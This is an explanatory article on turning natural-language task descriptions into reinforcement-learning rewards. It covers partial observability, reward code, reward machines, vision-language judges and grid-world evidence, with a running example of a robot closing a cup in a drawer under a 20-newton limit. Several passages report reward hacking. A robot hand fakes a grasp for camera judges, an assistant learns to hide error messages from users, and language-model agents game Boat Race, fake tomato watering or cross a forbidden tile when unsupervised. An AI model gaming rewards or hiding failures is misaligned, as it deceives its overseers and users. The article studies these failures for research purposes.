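# Reinforcement learning rewards written in natural language: how they are grounded, tested and made safe outside fully observed simulations

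## What does it mean to write a reward in natural language?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Normally a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. A language-specified reward is instead based on a description of the task in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the drawer". Software, usually a language model or a model that takes both images and text, turns the description into numbers.

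Writing a reward in natural language is appealing because it can be much quicker than writing a formula. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward that would make a simulated robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplied a backward-roll term by a weighted sum that included the robot's height and its backward slide. The robot did flip, though less elegantly than one trained on a person's choices between pairs of video clips. Anyone can write "do a backflip" in a few seconds, but those words must still be turned into a number that a learning algorithm can use.

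### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A *state* is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next or whether the task is done. The learner, or *agent*, picks an *action*, and the world moves to a new state. An *evaluator* (a program, a model or a person) then computes the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, and a *rollout* is one recorded attempt at the task. In the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

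Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 contributes about 0.90 after 10 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so a policy that finishes sooner scores higher. The sum also equals the total reward to expect if the run had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*).

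This formula doesn't include the designer's purpose, so training favours an unintended behaviour if it earns more reward than the intended one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains high reward without doing what the designer intended. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on video. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. The researchers fixed this particular trick by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

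### When part of the world is hidden

The judges in that example had a picture, and the picture left open whether the hand was touching anything. An *observation* is the part of the state that sensors deliver, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles. *Partial observability* is the condition in which observations do not determine the state. Its usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues define as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \Omega, O\rangle$:

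- $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

An agent in this position can keep a *belief*, a probability $b(s)$ for every state given the observations so far. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

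$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each plain square, moves east and does not observe the goal. Its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the probability of the last square rises to 0.74, so the agent has learned a good deal about its position from identical observations.

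To plan with beliefs, the agent needs a reward for them, and the natural choice is the average reward under its beliefs, $\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the agent then "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They consider this sound because their agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, but that guarantee no longer holds if the model is wrong.

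Discussions of partial observability often conflate two situations with different consequences. In one, a POMDP, the agent cannot observe the state directly, but the reward $R$ still depends on the true state. The agent therefore receives the correct reward even when it cannot tell what it did to produce it. In many simulated experiments, for example, the policy receives images while the simulator computes the reward from its own internal variables. Partial observability makes the task harder to do well, since the agent must remember, search and sometimes guess, but training still pushes the agent towards the real task.

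When the evaluator cannot see the state, the reward itself can be wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) isolates this problem by assuming that the policy sees everything and the human evaluator sees only observations. In its simplest example, a software assistant can install a driver and can send error messages where the user will never read them. The user cannot tell from a log without errors whether the assistant left the system alone or hid the message from a failed installation. If the user tends to assume that nothing failed, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Giving the agent better sensors does not help, because the evaluator is the one missing information.

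A robot that learns from a reward written in language usually faces both problems, and the agent and the evaluator may lack different information. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a lid on a pot. The policy received camera images and the position of the arm's end, while the evaluator, a vision-language model, received only video and an instruction.

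### A cup, a drawer and 20 newtons

The running example from here on is the instruction "put the cup in the drawer and close it, without pushing harder than 20 newtons". Twenty newtons is about the force needed to hold up a two-kilogram weight. The instruction requires the cup to end up in the drawer and the drawer to end up closed, and it limits how hard the robot can push at every moment of the attempt. A reward that enforces this limit may not satisfy the Markov assumption, because whether the robot has kept to the limit depends on its hardest push so far, which a snapshot of the scene does not contain unless someone has added it to the state.

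In a grid world, a small simulated board of square tiles, a program can look all of this up. Farama Foundation's *Key In Box* documents a similar task, in which a key lies inside a box and the agent has to open a door. The environment encodes each tile as three integers for the object, its colour and its state, and a door's state is 0 if open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked. According to gym-gridverse's *Source code for gym_gridverse.grid_object*, a box in that software holds a reference to the object inside it, which a single state integer cannot express. A reward program with access to the objects can still follow the reference to identify what is in the box. Tiles have no forces, but a designer could attach a number to each push, and the program could read that too.

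When a physical robot puts a cup in a drawer and closes it, the cup disappears from the camera image, so the last frame of a successful attempt may look exactly like the last frame of one in which the cup rolled behind the cabinet. Force is harder still to judge, because it never shows in the image. From a distance, a robot hand around a cup can look the same whether it is not touching the cup, touching it lightly or gripping it firmly (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026, *Visuo-Tactile World Models*). Training data may add to the problem. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, observe that standard robot datasets are full of labels like "pick up the cup" and leave out ones like "make a gentle press". A model trained on such data has had little chance to learn what words about force refer to.

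Engineers can add sensors, such as a switch on the drawer, a tracking marker on the cup or a force sensor at the wrist. This takes money and effort, and Huang and colleagues describe precise force sensors as expensive and fragile. It also removes some of the advantage of using cameras. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that a robot that learns from raw images must also get its reward from raw images, which can require a hand-designed perception system or extensive instrumentation of the surroundings. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) used a simulator that supplied the positions of Lego bricks, but finding the bricks on a real set-up would take extra equipment.

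### Three routes from a sentence to a reward

One approach is to have a language model write *reward code*, a program that computes the reward from named state variables. In the running example, the program might give a reward of 1 when the cup's coordinates lie inside the drawer and the drawer's gap is under a centimetre, and subtract a penalty whenever measured force exceeds 20. The program can only reward or penalise what the variables record. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) includes a rule in its prompt that the inputs "must contain only attributes of the provided environment class definition". If no variable records force, a program that follows this rule cannot penalise force above the limit.

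Another approach uses a *visual reward model* to score the images instead of relying on the variables. Gumbsch and colleagues write it as $\hat r_t = m(o_{1:t}, \ell)$, where the model $m$ takes the observations up to time $t$ and the instruction $\ell$ and returns an estimated reward. The estimate can be a yes or no about success or a percentage of progress. Some systems instead ask the model which of two images better fits the instruction and train a separate reward model on the answers. Others measure how closely an image matches a text. *VLM-RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language* does this with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. None of these methods needs the cup's coordinates, but their rewards can't reflect anything the camera misses.

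The remaining route translates the sentence into a *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task and gives reward on its transitions. The machine for the cup could have four states: cup outside, cup in the open drawer, finished, and failed. It moves between them according to *propositions*, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the cup is in the drawer" or "the force is above 20 newtons". Because the machine has recorded the cup going in, the reward does not depend on the cup staying visible. A *labelling function* must still decide from each observation which propositions hold, and Parac and Ardon note that such functions often rely on a simulator's internal state. Their own system has a language model write the machine and a vision-language model do the labelling from images, though force would still need a sensor.

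### What has to hold for the result to be reliable

Whichever route a designer takes, the sentence must express the speaker's intention, the translation must keep the sentence's meaning, the evaluator must be able to detect what the sentence mentions, and optimization must not exploit the errors that remain. Meeting one of these requirements does not make up for failing another. For example, even a perfect force sensor does not help if the speaker forgot to mention force.

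An ordinary instruction can leave a lot open. The drawer sentence, for example, doesn't specify whether the cup must stand upright, or whether the limit covers the grip on the cup as well as the push on the drawer. A person would fill these gaps from common sense, but a model may not fill them the same way. Experiments seldom test this directly, because they need a known correct reward to compare against. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) composed its natural-language specifications from the true reward function, to imitate what a human stakeholder might write. A language model then compared outcomes using the specification, and in nearly every setting this gave a reward closer to the true one than asking a model for the reward outright. The result is useful evidence about translating a specification into a reward, but much weaker evidence about specifications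 from people who have no reward function to copy from.

Translating an intention into a reward can fail even when the intention is plain. In the Lego task, the aim was to put a red block on a blue one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Popov and colleagues trace the flip to a grasping reward, written by people, that used the wrong reference point on the brick. Language models now do well at the comparable step of turning short commands into reward machines. In Parac and Ardon's tests, the generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs and malformed in the other six. Software can catch malformed machines, so a well-formed machine with the wrong meaning would be more worrying. The tests produced none, but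 the commands were short and the worlds simulated.

Detection currently seems to be the less reliable step. The same experiments included a simulated robot that had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. The trained policy succeeded 97% of the time with perfect labels and 53% with labels from the vision-language model. That model labelled closed drawers and windows least reliably, which is a problem for the running example. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists this kind of brittle grounding, where observations do not match the words, among the open problems of language-derived rewards, along with model biases and the need to verify against reward hacking.

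Some errors will survive all this, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Gumbsch and colleagues checked a vision-language model on clips of a robot moving a can. It recognized every real success, but it also passed 26% of the clips in which the task was not yet complete. During training, a policy that happens on a situation the model misjudges earns reward for returning to it, so these errors can do more harm than random ones, which would mostly slow learning. When the researchers trained a policy on such rewards in a nut-assembly task, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the assembly. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A reward that gave sensible behaviour with one algorithm therefore needs testing again with a better one.

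## What have grid worlds shown, and what do they leave out?

Much of the evidence for rewards written in language comes from grid worlds and other small simulations. MiniGrid is a widely used collection of grid worlds in which an agent moves around, picks things up and opens doors. In its DoorKey task, the agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. BabyAI builds on MiniGrid and gives the agent an instruction in English, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box".

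### What the simulator supplies

A grid world stores every object as exact symbols, so a short program can check without error whether the agent has done the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, chose MiniGrid partly because its success checks are unambiguous. A physical drawer, by contrast, can stop five millimetres short, and someone has to decide whether that counts as closed.

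Grid-world episodes also take very little compute to run. BabyAI has a scripted bot that solves every level, and Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) used it in *Minari* to record 170 datasets of 1,000 episodes each. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small language models to cross an island to a goal, with a penalty for every step. Several of the models learned to walk into the water, because that ended the episode before many penalties had built up. This is a useful finding that did no physical damage because it was made in a simulator, whereas the same behaviour could destroy a real robot.

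Grid worlds can be partly or fully observed, though people often describe them as fully observed. By default, a BabyAI agent sees only a small area around itself and has to explore to find the rest. Full-view versions also exist, and Younis and colleagues recorded every level both ways. The choice of view greatly affects difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the full MiniGrid board so that it would not need memory, belief updates or exploration. They had noticed that language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when part of the grid was hidden and often retraced their steps for no reason.

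Even when the agent sees only part of the grid, the success check in standard BabyAI still uses the whole grid. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what happens when the evaluator also has incomplete information.

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs describing how a partly hidden grid works, including its reward, from ten recorded attempts without labels for the hidden state. The resulting agents performed about as well as those from an earlier method that had access to the hidden states. However, a robot's camera provides neither the correct rewards included in the recordings nor the list of symbolic fields the researchers supplied, such as the agent's position and the object it was carrying.

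### Early evidence for and against language rewards

In an influential early demonstration, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to grade an agent during training in text games, which offer much the same convenience as grids. Each prompt contained a task description, the user's objective, the outcome of an episode in words, and a question about whether the outcome met the objective. A hand-written program turned the answer into a reward of 0 or 1.

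One of the tasks was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. A user might want the agent to reject any offer below 30%. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and an ordinary trained classifier did about equally well. Given one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the classifier, which could not read the explanation, got worse. When the researchers removed the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67% on average and the trained agents' accuracy fell by 28.8%.

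The other tasks were simple two-player games with well-known objectives, such as equal payoffs, and a negotiation in which the user wanted the agent to negotiate in a particular style. Averaged across the tasks, the agents were 35% more accurate than the baselines. In a pilot study, ten people rated agents trained on their own objective as much better aligned with it than agents trained on a different one. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a stated preference to a described outcome. But a hand-written program produced each description, so the experiments didn't test whether GPT-3 could work out what had happened.

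*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) reported a less encouraging result for language reward shaping, which adds extra reward when an agent's behaviour matches an instruction. The study used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the ordinary reward is rare. The paper identified partial credit as the problem. A learned model gives a single score for how well a video clip matches a sentence, and the score varies smoothly, so behaviour that satisfies only part of the sentence still earns some reward. For example, "Cut down the tree" specifies both an action and an object, and an agent can get one right without the other.

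Their analysis shows why this slows learning. In the type of algorithm they studied, part of each update pushes the policy towards behaviour that reaches the goal. The strength of that push depends on

$$\mathbb{E}[G^{\Pi_G}]-\mathbb{E}[G^{\Pi_L}],$$

where $G$ is the total reward in an episode, $\Pi_G$ is the set of policies that reach the goal, and $\Pi_L$ is a set of policies that only partly match the instruction. Partial credit raises the second term, so the difference shrinks.

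To check that the cause was partial credit and not a poor model, the researchers replaced the model with a program that compared the agent's moves with known correct ones. In every row below, the agent also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The learning score is wins during training divided by episodes.

| Added language reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
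| Program: complete matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Program: smaller reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Program: order of steps also ignored | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

When the program did not account for the order of the steps, the agent kept heading for the door mentioned in the last sentence without first fetching the key. A similar reward for the cup task could teach a robot to shut an empty drawer.

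Language rewards helped in some cases. Without the bonus for unfamiliar states, the agent failed in every room, but adding a reward for complete matches let it succeed. In the easiest room, agents with language rewards learned faster than the agent with only the bonus. The researchers suggest that partial credit may do less damage when the agent has few possible actions. Grid worlds usually offer only a handful, so they may understate the problem.

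### Recovering reward code from demonstrations

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write a correct reward program without being told the task. The program's content comes from demonstrations, so this isn't quite a language-specified reward, but the experiment is still a good test of whether a model can connect a task to the right variables.

The language model first sees states from expert attempts and from random ones, and writes a set of candidate reward programs in Python. The system then scores each program $r$ by how well it separates the two groups:

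$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))].$$

Here $S_e$ contains the expert states, $S_n$ contains the others, and $D_r(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the reward. The model receives the programs and the states they scored badly, then rewrites the programs. The system keeps the best versions and repeats the process. It can also train a policy on the best program and add that policy's attempts to $S_n$, which may expose loopholes. The BabyAI experiments did not need this step.

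On 20 BabyAI levels, eight expert attempts per level were enough to produce reward programs that separated the two groups perfectly on new data. Policies trained on these programs usually did as well as policies trained on the true reward. On a task that required opening two doors, both kinds of policy succeeded every time, while GAIL, a standard imitation method, succeeded 37% of the time even with 2,000 expert attempts. When one reward program covered many tasks, policies trained on it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL.

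Two details make the comparison with GAIL less striking. GRACE's programs read the full grid as exact symbols, while the GAIL baseline learned its reward from pictures of the grid, so some of the gap may come from the difference in input. BabyAI also ends an episode on success, so the simulator in effect labelled the data by letting the researchers treat the last state of each expert attempt as a correct example.

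Perfect separation did not guarantee a useful reward either. On a new level where the agent had to open a matching door, policies trained on GRACE's program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward. In other cases the program was correct but gave so little guidance that the agent got stuck. Asking the language model to reward intermediate progress helped.

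The method did less well on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards scored 5,809 or 5,921, depending on the language model, while GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 expert attempts. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason over such long arrays. They also consider neural networks better suited than code to raw pixels, which is a serious limitation for a robot that relies on cameras.

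### Judging pictures of a grid

A grid can also test evaluators that work from images, because the simulator provides the right answer. The GridWM-Judge benchmark does this with MiniGrid. It began with three tasks for vision-language models: predicting the next image after an action, describing a single image, and deciding from a series of images whether an attempt succeeded. The early abstract, *GridWM-Judge*, covers 13 models and reports that verdicts on the same attempt could change with the wording of the question, the order of the images or how they were drawn. Better prediction of the next image did not make a model's verdicts more stable. Weaker models were often stable only because they gave almost the same answer every time.

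Zhang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to five tasks and 1,202 items. One new task tests whether a model can track an object over time. The other pairs a successful attempt with a failed one in which the actions are the same but something small has changed, such as the goal being removed. A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the success and rejects the failure, so always giving the same answer scores zero and tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25% on average.

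The results were poor for such simple pictures. Ten models scored between 17.5% and 28.2% on the four-option next-image task, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 did best at describing images, but only 11.1% of its descriptions reached 90% of the available marks. On a larger set of 432 success-and-failure pairs, GPT-5.4 judged 32.2% correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged only 8.8% correctly because it rejected most of the successes as well as the failures.

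The image format also seemed to matter. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful attempts when the frames were combined into one picture, and 78% when they were shown as separate pictures. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both formats, but it accepted only one success in 18.

The evidence about harmless changes is weaker than the early abstract suggests. The comparison above used 18 attempts per model, and the two formats also differed in prompt wording. Zhang and colleagues made 180 comparisons of image order, noise and style, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The low scores on the pairs are a firmer finding, at least for these models, though newer ones may well do better.

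In a further experiment on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 46.9% from images and 76.5% when given the simulator's state in symbols. Reading the images was therefore a large part of the difficulty, though GPT-5.4 still got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong from the symbols. An experiment that gives the evaluator symbols would miss most of the difficulty.

### What happens when an agent optimizes a flawed reward

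AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small environments, some of which give the agent a visible reward and keep a separate hidden score for what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao converted them to text and tested four language models as agents. In one environment, a short path crosses a forbidden tile, and crossing it reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, out of roughly 40 on each. In another, where the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead make them look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score.

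Other results were more mixed. Boat Race rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a nearly perfect hidden score. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the same Qwen model earned a very high hidden score by accident, because it misidentified the switch-off tile as something to collect.

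The prompts did not mention the goal, so some of the low scores may reflect confusion about the task. To check this, the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the maximum of about 45.

Training on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score. Before training, smaller Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters did badly on both. After training, the two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 in Boat Race by stepping back and forth, but their hidden score was near zero. They found this exploit early and never tried a full lap, so the algorithm had no better behaviour to reinforce. Longer histories, prompts that encouraged exploration and finer-grained credit for individual steps did not solve the problem in the environments where the researchers tried them.

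### Which requirements grid results can support

Grid-world results give the most support to translating language into rewards. Language models can often write a reward that keeps a task's meaning when the task is short and its variables are clean. GRACE shows this for rewards written as code, and Parac and Ardon found much the same for reward machines in experiments that included a grid world called GeoGrid.

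Grid-world experiments can repeatedly show, with little compute, that an agent optimizing a reward will exploit a particular flaw in it. But they can't establish that a reward is safe from exploitation on a robot, where the flaws will be different, such as a bad camera angle or a cup that slips behind the cabinet.

Grid-world experiments mostly don't test detection, because the evaluator usually reads the state directly. Those that use pictures of grids test a small part of it. If a model misreads clean, flat tiles, there is little reason to trust it in a cluttered kitchen, but a model that reads them perfectly could still fail there. Grid worlds don't test force either. Even HazardWorld, a grid benchmark that states its safety limits in sentences, covers which tiles to avoid, not how hard to push.

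Grid worlds are least useful for testing whether a sentence expresses what its speaker wants. In BabyAI, a program generates each instruction from the same goal that the success check uses, so the two always match. The ten-person pilot by Kwon and colleagues is a rare test with people's own objectives, but it used a negotiation game rather than a grid world. Someone who asks a robot to put a cup away has no success check, and may realize they wanted the cup kept upright only after finding it on its side.

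## How does a sentence become reward code?

The usual method of producing reward code has five steps:

1. A designer writes a prompt containing the task description and the variables that the simulator provides.
2. A language model writes a reward program, and the designer's software runs it to catch errors.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the program's rewards.
4. The language model receives feedback on the result, either as numbers from the training run or as a person's comments on a video.
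5. The model revises the program, and training starts again.

Three systems from 2023 established most of this method. They differ mainly in how much of the program the language model writes and where the feedback comes from.

### Writing the program

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model a fairly narrow job. People wrote a set of reward terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose which ones to use and filled in the numbers. The total reward was

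$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap between what the robot is doing and a target $\psi_i$, such as a desired body height. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a nonnegative penalty, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that penalty counts. The reward is highest when every gap is zero.

Researchers had GPT-4 turn a sentence into reward code in two stages. Given the command to make a robot dog stand up on two feet, the model first filled in a template describing the motion in words: the torso pitched up by 90 degrees and 0.7 metres off the ground, with both front feet lifted to the same height. The researchers then prompted it for code that set these targets. They split the job because language models could describe complicated motions well but often failed to write rewards for them directly.

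The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. A baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills handled 50%. Neither result involved reinforcement learning, because a planner recalculated the robot's next few actions at every step. A user could therefore see the effect of a new instruction almost immediately, but the results provide little evidence about whether a policy could learn from the same rewards.

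In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the whole reward program. Their prompt described the simulator as Python classes that listed, for example, each cube's position and a function for checking whether the gripper was holding something. Running each program and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. This step catches programs that crash, but not those that run and reward the wrong thing.

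*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the prompt as well. A script copied the simulator source code that defines the observations, and GPT-4 received this code along with the task description. The prompt allowed the reward program to read only the simulator's own variables, so GPT-4 could not write a reward that required a missing sensor. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* later reused this rule.

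### Feedback and revision

The first program generated is often good enough for a simple task. Xie and colleagues tested such programs on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as policies trained on experts' code, or better.

Stacking one cube on another was harder. The researchers watched videos of the trained policy and described in plain language what had gone wrong, and GPT-4 then revised the code. Two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the original prompt included a worked example from another task. Without one, the first program was worse and the feedback helped less.

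Feedback can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. When the researchers told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it ended up with the wrong side facing up because the instruction did not specify which side. The person giving feedback noticed the omission only after seeing the result, then fixed it with one sentence.

Eureka replaced most of the human feedback with a search. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs and the system trained a policy on each. The system kept the program whose policy did best on a separate task score and gave GPT-4 a record of how that score and each part of the reward had changed during training. A run of five rounds took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

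Ma and colleagues tried this on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on 24 of the tasks (83%). When GPT-4 received only the task score instead of the detailed feedback, results on a subset of the tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

These results depend heavily on the task score, which people wrote in advance as a formula over the simulator's variables. In the cabinet task, for example, an attempt succeeds if the door's position variable exceeds 0.39. Anyone who uses Eureka in this way therefore already needs a program that recognizes success. GPT-4 contributes a reward that is easier to learn from, with credit for intermediate steps.

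The search could even make up for a wrong sentence. The official description of the DoorCloseInward task is to open a closed door, which contradicts the task's name. The task's score counts an attempt as successful when the door-handle distance is below 0.5, which suggests a closed door. Since the search selects programs by this score, it could still choose one that doesn't follow the description.

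The reverse problem is more worrying for safety. Suppose the score for the cup task measures whether the cup is in the drawer and the drawer is closed, but not how much force the robot uses. Nothing in the search then favours a program that penalizes hard pushes. Eureka's feedback prompt also advises the model to consider discarding any part of the reward that hardly changes during training. This could include a force penalty that stays at zero because the robot is keeping within the limit. A designer can avoid this by including force in the score, but only after noticing that the score differs from the sentence.

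Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's written comments when training a simulated humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people a video of this runner and a video of the runner from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower. The score measured only forward speed, while the person writing the comments had asked for safer and more stable running.

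### Reward code for the cup and the drawer

A program for "put the cup in the drawer and close it, without pushing harder than 20 newtons" might look like this:

```python
def compute_reward(cup_pos, drawer, gap, force, last_step):
    cup_in = drawer.contains(cup_pos)
    closed = gap < 0.01                  # metres
    excess = max(0.0, force - 20.0)      # newtons over the limit
    reward = -W_FORCE * excess           # charged at every step
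    if last_step:
        reward += W_CUP * cup_in
        reward += W_CLOSED * (cup_in and closed)
    return reward
```

The program is short enough to check by eye. For example, closing an empty drawer earns nothing, because the reward for closing also requires the cup to be inside. But the three weights in capitals still need values, and the sentence does not supply them.

Suppose `W_CUP` and `W_CLOSED` are both 1 and the drawer sticks, so that closing it takes a push of 30 newtons, 10 over the limit, for five steps. Ignoring the discount factor, a robot that puts the cup in and closes the drawer gets a reward of $2-50\,W_{\text{FORCE}}$, while one that puts the cup in and leaves the drawer open gets 1. Programs that set `W_FORCE` to 0.01 and 0.1 are both plausible translations of the same sentence. With 0.01, the reward for closing the drawer is 1.5, so training favours breaking the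 limit. With 0.1, it is −3, so training favours leaving the drawer open.

A larger weight doesn't fully solve the problem. With `W_FORCE` at 0.1, closing a drawer that needs 21 newtons for five steps still earns 1.5, while leaving it open earns 1. With any finite weight, the robot will use too much force whenever closing the drawer adds more reward than the penalty removes. The instruction reads more like a strict limit. A program could instead cancel the whole reward once the force passes 20 newtons, but it would need to store the highest force so far.

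A language model that writes reward code may copy its reward weights from an example in its prompt. In the code that Xie and colleagues published, the experts' program for lifting a cube gives 0.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for success, while GPT-4's gives 1 and 5. For moving a cube to a target, the experts' program gives 1 and 5, while GPT-4's gives 0.25 and 2.25. In each case GPT-4 used the experts' numbers for the other task. Its prompt included one worked example from a different task, so it may have copied them.

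The copied numbers did no apparent harm, and on the second task GPT-4's program outperformed the experts'. Grasping the cube helps get it to the target, so many different weights lead to the same behaviour. Weights matter much more when two parts of an instruction conflict, such as closing a sticky drawer and pushing gently. Success on ordinary pick-and-place tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will choose sensible weights for a safety limit.

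The other difficulty is that each term needs a variable. Xie and colleagues note that with reward code "the reward does not need to handle perception", which is true as long as a simulator supplies the variables. After training in simulation, they moved two of their policies to a physical robot arm. They no longer needed the reward code, but they had to estimate the positions of the cubes from a depth camera because the policies took those positions as inputs.

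A designer who wants to keep training on the physical robot, or to check its work with the program, has to estimate every variable the program uses. If the estimate of `gap` is a centimetre too low, the program will count a drawer that is almost two centimetres open as closed. Once the drawer hides the cup, `cup_pos` will be a guess.

If a variable is missing, a language model may use a substitute. In a program for turning a tap, GPT-4 wrote a comment about penalizing actions that could damage the robot, but the code below it penalized the size of the robot's movement commands. Large movements may well be riskier on average, but a robot can also push hard while barely moving, for example by leaning on a jammed drawer. The penalty could easily miss this, so the comment makes the code look safer than it is.

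### Instructions about how to do a task

Research after 2023 has tried to make the search use past attempts better, and to capture instructions about how a task should be done as well as its result. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems from the intervening years. One of them, R*, evolves the program's structure and separately learns its numerical parameters from preferences between attempts.

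*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (February 2026) uses a language model to write two rewards for long tasks made up of subtasks. The high-level reward, $r_H(o^-,s,o)$, applies to choosing subtask $o$ in state $s$ after finishing subtask $o^-$. Because it depends on the previous subtask, it can express a preference about the order of subtasks, which is hard to do with the usual kind of reward that depends only on the current state and action. The low-level reward, $r_L(s,o,a)$, applies to taking action $a$ in state $s$ while carrying out subtask $o$.

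In the running example, the subtasks could be fetching the cup, placing it and closing the drawer. The high-level reward could penalize choosing to close the drawer straight after fetching the cup. The low-level reward could apply one force penalty while the robot grips the cup and a stricter one while it pushes the drawer.

The paper proves that such pairs of rewards can express strictly more than a single reward. In its experiments, which included human participants, agents trained this way completed their tasks and followed the instructions better than agents with a single reward. Unlike Eureka, the method uses a score only for the final evaluation. However, the designer has to supply the list of subtasks, a reward for the overall task and a reward for completing each subtask, while the language model adds only the part about how to behave.

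ROOT, from October 2026, handles instructions about styles of movement. A robot dog told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs, drag the hind ones, and still satisfy a reward for moving forward. After training each policy, ROOT uses a video-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe how the policy's movement differs from the request. It stores this description with the reward program and the training statistics in a tree of all earlier attempts.

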